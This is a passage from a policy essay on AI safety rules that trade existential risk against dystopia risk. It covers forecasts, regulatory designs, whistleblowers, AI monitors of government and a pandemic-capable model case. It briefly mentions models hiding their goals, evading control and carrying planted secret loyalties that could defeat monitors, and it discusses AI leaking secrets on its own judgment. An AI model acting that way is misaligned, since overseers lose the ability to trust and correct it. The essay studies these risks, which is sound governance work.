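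Dividing the July 2025 figure of 24.7% for AI-Dystopia by the 83.5% chance of avoiding Paperclipalypse gives about 30%, but this is an unreliable estimate of *q* because AI-Dystopia doesn't have to be permanent or involve rule by a few people. Aaronson and Barak say that some people might call a future Futurama while others called the same future AI-Dystopia. Their list also leaves out the critics' main fear, a superintelligence that obeys a small group. Singularia's kind AI rulers would also count as X-risk if nobody could ever remove them.

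The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers both kinds of danger in a survey conducted from 19 May to 10 June. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median expert forecast a 10% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, compared with 2% if progress is slow. Under rapid progress, the forecast chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040 was roughly 25%. But killing a tenth of humanity is far from extinction, and several countries could turn authoritarian without creating a permanent dystopia. The two scenarios also vary only the speed of AI progress and don't compare different legal requirements.

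### Forecasting the effect of a safety rule

The fourth premise depends on how much a measure would change each risk, so even perfect forecasts of *p* and *q* would not be enough. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to forecasting such a change. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years, first if organisations and governments carried on as usual and then if they adopted "pragmatic mitigations". The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome in the first case and only five in the second, but those five included the centralisation of power.

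The experts expected the mitigations to help overall but still saw a considerable danger of concentrated power. Their answers don't show how much of that danger the mitigations would cause or prevent, because they judged the mitigations as a package. An event could also count as a catastrophe with as little as $100 billion in financial losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their severity scale may have rated authoritarian lock-in too low, since it might belong with events that kill more than 100 million people.

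No known forecast isolates the effect of a single AI safety policy on both existential risk and dystopia risk. Forecasters have tried to judge policies before. In 2023, for example, Metaculus held a two-day workshop to evaluate ways of reducing AI risk. A forecasting site could ask forecasters to estimate the chances of extinction and of lasting dystopia if Congress passes a licensing law and if it doesn't.

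But the difference between the answers could be misleading. Suppose Congress would pass the law only after an AI system nearly escaped human control. Forecasters would then expect the world with the law to be more dangerous, even if the law itself made it safer. To isolate the law's effect, forecasters would have to estimate the danger with and without the law, assuming a coin toss decided whether it passed.

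## Rules designed to reduce both risks

A safety rule adds to D-risk when it gives somebody power over advanced AI that nobody else can check. A law that let one minister ban any model "in the public interest" would do this, but a law that made large developers protect their model weights from theft would not, because it would give nobody a new veto. The trade-off therefore depends heavily on how legislators design a rule, although some dangers are hard to prevent under any design.

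### Limits tied to measured dangers

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak asks for restrictions that address "specific measurable risks" rather than hypothetical ones. For example, a law might forbid the release of a model if novices using it complete the laboratory steps for making a virus much more often than novices using the internet. Such a law would reduce the X-risk from misuse. It would add little D-risk, because an official who disliked the developer's politics could not change the result, and a model that passed could be released to anyone.

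A law that applies only to models with dangerous properties could miss some of the worst dangers, such as a model that hides its goals, because nobody can yet measure them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that such a law also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous properties. Legislators could avoid this by requiring every large developer to undergo tests run by someone else.

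*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, so that nobody builds autonomous, general-purpose systems smarter than people. Aguirre would impose the caps without waiting for measurements, and he thinks they would also prevent a few giant companies from absorbing much of the economy. If the caps bound governments and leading companies equally, nobody would have a superintelligence to abuse. But Koonin (2026) argues that limits on frontier AI are much harder to verify than earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses. A government that secretly broke the caps while everyone else obeyed them would have the monopoly that critics fear.

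### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies that spend a lot on AI, for example more than $1 billion a year on research and development. They think limits based on training computation go out of date too quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computation on each question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, yet it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

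A law about companies can also cover dangers that do not come from any single model. An employee might sabotage a safety system, a spy might steal a research method, or hundreds of small models might together do what none could do alone. The duties could increase with the size of the company, from disclosure to independent audits and a chief risk officer who reports to the board. Start-ups would have no new costs, so the law would be unlikely to concentrate the market. A large developer might split up to stay below the threshold, but courts already treat related companies as one business in banking and labour law. The more serious gap is that a small company's model could become dangerous too.

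*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that private bodies could supervise these companies. The government would authorise several bodies to certify developers, and each developer could choose one or go without certification. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. The bodies would compete on cost and methods, and the government would review their licences periodically, according to the summary in *Liability for Misuse of Models*.

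Ball's plan adds very little D-risk, since no single board could exclude a developer. Its effect on X-risk is less certain, because reckless developers might not join and the private bodies might compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed, while being paid by the banks that sold them. Ball includes safeguards against this kind of competition. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports the general approach but thinks it has limits for transformative AI and for national security projects. For example, a company that kept its strongest model for itself would have no customers whose misuse of it could lead to lawsuits, so the company would gain little from Ball's reward.

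*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a regulatory body that frontier AI developers would have to join. Its model, FINRA, is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. Google has proposed a similar body for AI, and the US Treasury Secretary has reportedly helped to develop a plan for one. In Thomas's version, developers would elect some of the board, but independent members would outnumber the developers' representatives by two or three. A new independent member would need majority support from each group, and only the board could remove its members. A government supervisor would approve the rules and could write its own if the board failed to act. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

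Sharing control like this makes it harder for a company or a president to capture the whole system, but it can also make the system slow to act or too quick to block safe models. If three independent bodies must all agree to stop a dangerous model, and each has an 80% chance of recognising the danger, they will stop it only 51% of the time. If any one of them can stop a model alone, and each wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, they will block 27% of safe models. A compromise is to let any of them impose a short pause but require the others to agree to extend it.

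### Blocking powers that expire

A rule could let an official order a model stopped for a few days, then require the official to persuade a court that the danger was real. The order would end on a fixed date unless the government brought fresh evidence. The state could still act within hours, but an official who wanted to punish a company could not keep its model off the market for long. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's first order could last six weeks without a judge reviewing the danger.

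Courts can only do this job if the law states what counts as too dangerous, because a judge cannot easily decide whether an official has correctly applied a standard that nobody has written down. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration has regularly prevented releases "based on unspecified criteria".

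Judges may also defer to the government on technical or secret matters. In *Pentagon Anthropic Deadlock Demands Thorough Checks on AI Use*, Werfel notes that one court in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon appeared to uphold a contractor's right to limit how the government uses its technology. But another court left the company barred from Pentagon contracts while it considered the case.

### Disclosure and whistleblowers

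Companies could hide both a dangerous model and an unfair advantage by using their best systems only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that large developers should report regularly on major new abilities in any model they are training, storing or using. Officials could learn from the reports about a model that might escape before its release, and legislators could learn that a company had been using a system far better than anything its rivals could buy.

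Disclosure makes people safer only if someone acts on it. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no law requires developers' safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments. Disclosure therefore works best when an authority can order companies to correct faults.

The government's own use of AI is harder to expose because much of it is secret. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that Congress cannot foresee every choice involved, but that relying on the executive's good faith would be unwise. "Advice and consent" is the American term for the Senate's role in approving treaties and senior appointments. Legislators could hold a similar vote before the army first let AI select targets, for example.

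Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) calls for independent inspectors to enforce ethical standards for government AI. It also describes how such oversight can fail, noting that in 2025 the Trump administration fired inspectors general and avoided or ignored transparency requirements. Inspectors who worked for the legislature would be safer from dismissal by the people they were investigating, but they would still need a way to force agencies to hand over records.

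Employees can reveal what official reports leave out. Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. A law that cancelled such promises and protected people who reported dangers to a regulator would help against both risks, because the same engineer might discover that a model was evading control or that an executive had built a secret loyalty into it. But employees may misread what they see, and a company can restrict its most sensitive work to a very small group.

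### Strong AI for courts, legislatures and the press

Whistleblowers can protect the public only while people do the work. In Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), Barak imagines an American tax agency staffed by AI, and he thinks current models could already do much of its work. The agency's leaders could investigate their political enemies on a large scale, and no employee would resign or call a newspaper. Even an honest AI auditor would see little beyond its own task, so it could not tell that somebody had chosen the taxpayer for political reasons.

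Barak therefore thinks it would be a mistake to rely on a model's good character to prevent a power grab. He also doesn't want models to have the independence this would require. He believes Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance were good for civil liberties, but he would not want an AI system to decide to leak secrets. He expects armed forces to want predictable systems too, and to press for models that rarely refuse.

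A model could refuse an order without leaking anything, so a model's character may matter more than Barak acknowledges. A model that refused to take part in a coup would preserve some of the protection that disobedient soldiers and officials provide now, but it would first have to recognise that the order was part of a coup.

Barak wants to give powerful AI to the people who watch the government, including courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens. Courts and legislatures have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI, so they may be unable to check officials who use it. An AI monitor could read every document in an investigation, which would stop an agency from hiding wrongdoing in a million pages. It could also be shown secrets that no human inspector is allowed to see, because its operators could erase its memory afterwards.

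A monitor that saw all the tax agency's files could notice what the individual auditors missed. Suppose 1% of taxpayers have given money to the opposition and the agency audits 10,000 people. If it chose them at random, it would audit about 100 donors and would almost never audit more than 140. A monitor that counted 200 would have good reason to suspect political targeting, even if every file looked normal. It would still have to compare donors with other people on similar incomes, since rich people may donate more and attract more audits.

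This kind of oversight could also reduce existential risk, because the same monitor might catch an AI system breaking its instructions. It could fail if a developer planted a secret loyalty in both the government's model and the monitor, so an oversight body should use models from several suppliers. Barak thinks today's models make mistakes but do not conspire with one another, though he accepts that this could change as they become more capable.

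Funding and procurement rules could also be obstacles. Ball told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in 2025 that American agencies that had cut their staff could not spend the savings on AI, because the money for AI came from a separate technology budget. Courts and parliamentary committees with similar rules would stay behind. Even an excellent monitor would only produce evidence, and somebody with the power to stop the abuse would still have to act on it.

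Barak works for OpenAI, which supplies models to the Pentagon and might benefit if people stopped expecting models to refuse government orders. That is a reason to be somewhat careful with his argument against relying on a model's character. But his proposal would also expose OpenAI's government customers to more scrutiny.

### Independent laboratories

Overseers also need advice from frontier AI experts who do not work for the companies. Asawa and Gonzalez compare this with nuclear weapons. Governments kept the designs secret, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and challenge official policy. Public research institutions, such as Konwinski's proposed commons, could train independent experts in AI, improve safety research and make it harder for companies to mislead regulators. But they would need scarce chips and expensive staff, and thieves might target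 their work. They would also need permanent funding, because the leading labs began with similar public-spirited aims and turned to investors as their costs grew.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on modern AI, has proposed laboratories with the narrower purpose of building AI to defend against rogue AI. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he warns that licensing and limits on open-weight models could give a few labs dangerous power. But he also thinks that regulation cannot prevent every rogue AI, and that humanity therefore needs a second line of defence in AI systems that are safe, loyal to human interests and at least as capable as any rogue.

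He would spread this work across independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies. Governments would provide most of the money, and an international body would set common safety standards. The laboratories would share discoveries with each other but keep dangerous research from the public. Their rules would forbid them from helping any country or company gain military or economic dominance. If one country became a dictatorship, the others would have comparable AI to resist it with. If one laboratory lost control of a system, that system would face several others of similar strength.

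But every extra laboratory is another place where something can go wrong. If each has a 1% chance of creating a rogue AI, the chance that at least one of five does so is 4.9%. Five laboratories would then be safer than one only if the others could contain about four in five of the rogue systems. That might be realistic for computer viruses, but it would be much harder if a rogue AI released a pandemic before anyone knew the AI existed.

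Secrecy also makes the laboratories hard for citizens to supervise. The laboratories would work closely with national security agencies that might want to use their discoveries, and Bengio relies on rules negotiated between several governments to prevent this. In a later essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he suggests ways to open up private companies that might suit these laboratories too. Boards would include independent scientists and members of civil society, and trustworthy outside researchers could inspect a system's code under technical controls that prevented copying.

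### The narrow corridor

Nearly all these designs give more power both to the state and to the people who watch it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson make a general argument for doing so in their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*. They argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to enforce the law and a society strong enough to restrain the state. People live at the mercy of warlords or oppressive customs if the state is too weak, and under a despot if it is too strong. Free countries occupy a narrow corridor between the two, and they stay there only while the state and society keep pace with each other.

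Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) that advanced AI could push a country out of the corridor between despotism and a state too weak to govern. A government that used AI for surveillance and replaced its officials with obedient software could become despotic. But if AI spread quickly to companies, gangs and private citizens while the government failed to adapt, the state might lose the ability to govern them. The danger could come from changes in how individual officials make decisions, how agencies are organised, or how citizens influence their government. Bullock and his colleagues recommend technical safeguards, human oversight of automated government, and rules that adapt as the technology changes.

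On this view, rejecting every safety rule would not necessarily protect freedom, because a state too weak to restrain a powerful AI company could not protect its citizens from that company. Each new state power should come with a new way to check it. For instance, if officials gain the right to inspect laboratories, Congress should gain the staff and AI it needs to oversee those officials.

But legislators cannot tell from the metaphor where the corridor's edges are, or whether AI might close it. If one person at home could start a pandemic, a state strong enough to stop every such person might be too strong for its citizens to remain free.

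### A model that could help start a pandemic

Suppose a company has finished a new model. In official tests, novices using it complete most of the laboratory steps for making a dangerous virus, while novices using only the internet rarely do. The government wants to stop the model's release.

If the company plans to keep the weights private and sell access, the designs described above work fairly well. An official orders a 72-hour pause. A judge then hears from the government, the company and an independent biologist, in private because the evidence could help an attacker. The judge can choose an option between a ban and unrestricted access. For example, the company could release a version that refuses dangerous biological requests and passes a retest, while approved vaccine researchers use the full version. Barak suggests that AI monitors could watch for misuse under strict rules about what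 they may report, so that no employee needs to read customers' conversations. The order ends after three months unless the government shows that the model still fails the test.

It is hard to decide how much proof the government should need to block a model's release. In most American civil cases, a claimant must show that its claim is more likely true than false. Under that standard, a judge would have to allow a release that carried a 40% chance of a pandemic. But if a 0.1% chance were enough to block a model, officials could stop almost any release, because nobody can reliably tell 0.1% from 0.01%. A better test would be whether the model greatly increases novices' success, which an experiment can measure.

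Experiments can also be inconclusive. The laboratory trial with novices did not establish whether AI had helped them, and a larger trial might take months. Until it finished, either the company would have to accept a delay that might prove unnecessary, or the public would have to accept the risk. A legislature would have to decide which, and no court procedure can settle that choice.

The government might also keep using the model it had blocked, as it could under the FRONTIER Act. Deleting every copy would prevent this but would deprive vaccine researchers of a valuable tool. Inspectors could instead check that officials used the model only for defence. However, inspectors who found abuse would have to explain it to legislators without revealing how to make the weapon.

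The conflict is sharper if the company wants to publish the weights, because it could never withdraw them. A temporary ban helps only if something, such as better screening of DNA orders, makes publication safer before it ends. Here is an invented example of how that could work:

| Situation | Attackers stopped by model refusals | Then stopped by DNA screening | Then stopped by police | Attackers who get through |
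|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 70% | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| Open weights, same screening | 0% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Open weights, better screening | 0% | 95% | 50% | 2.5% |

In this example, improving the screening makes up for the loss of the refusals. Real defences would be less independent of one another, because an attacker skilled enough to evade one might evade the rest. Ball gave Wiblin the example of a buyer who orders many pieces of DNA, each just too short to trigger a check, and joins them later. If better defences never made publication safe enough, the government would have to keep renewing its order, and the temporary ban would become permanent.

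Blocking one company would also achieve less once open-weight developers, including foreign ones, caught up. Thomas would let American companies deploy foreign open-weight models only if the models met domestic safety requirements, and the supervisor would keep a register of approved models. This rule would cover cloud providers and most businesses. But Thomas admits that a determined user could still get a foreign model, and the state could stop that person only by monitoring private computers.

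Ball told Wiblin that he would not go that far. He said that trying to be certain of stopping every malicious developer would lead to "massive government intrusion into private life". He would rather make attacks difficult and accept that some people might get past the early defences. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread widely. They write that governments might conceivably need strict limits on who may possess powerful models, but that such limits would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

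Whether Ball's approach is acceptable depends on how much damage the few successful attackers could do. If vaccines and protective equipment could contain an outbreak, a free society could live with the risk, as it does with other crimes. If one successful attack could kill billions, society might not survive many mistakes, and the surveillance needed to prevent them would have to last as long as the danger. A right of appeal would protect people from unfair searches, but permanent surveillance of every home computer would still be incompatible with a free society.
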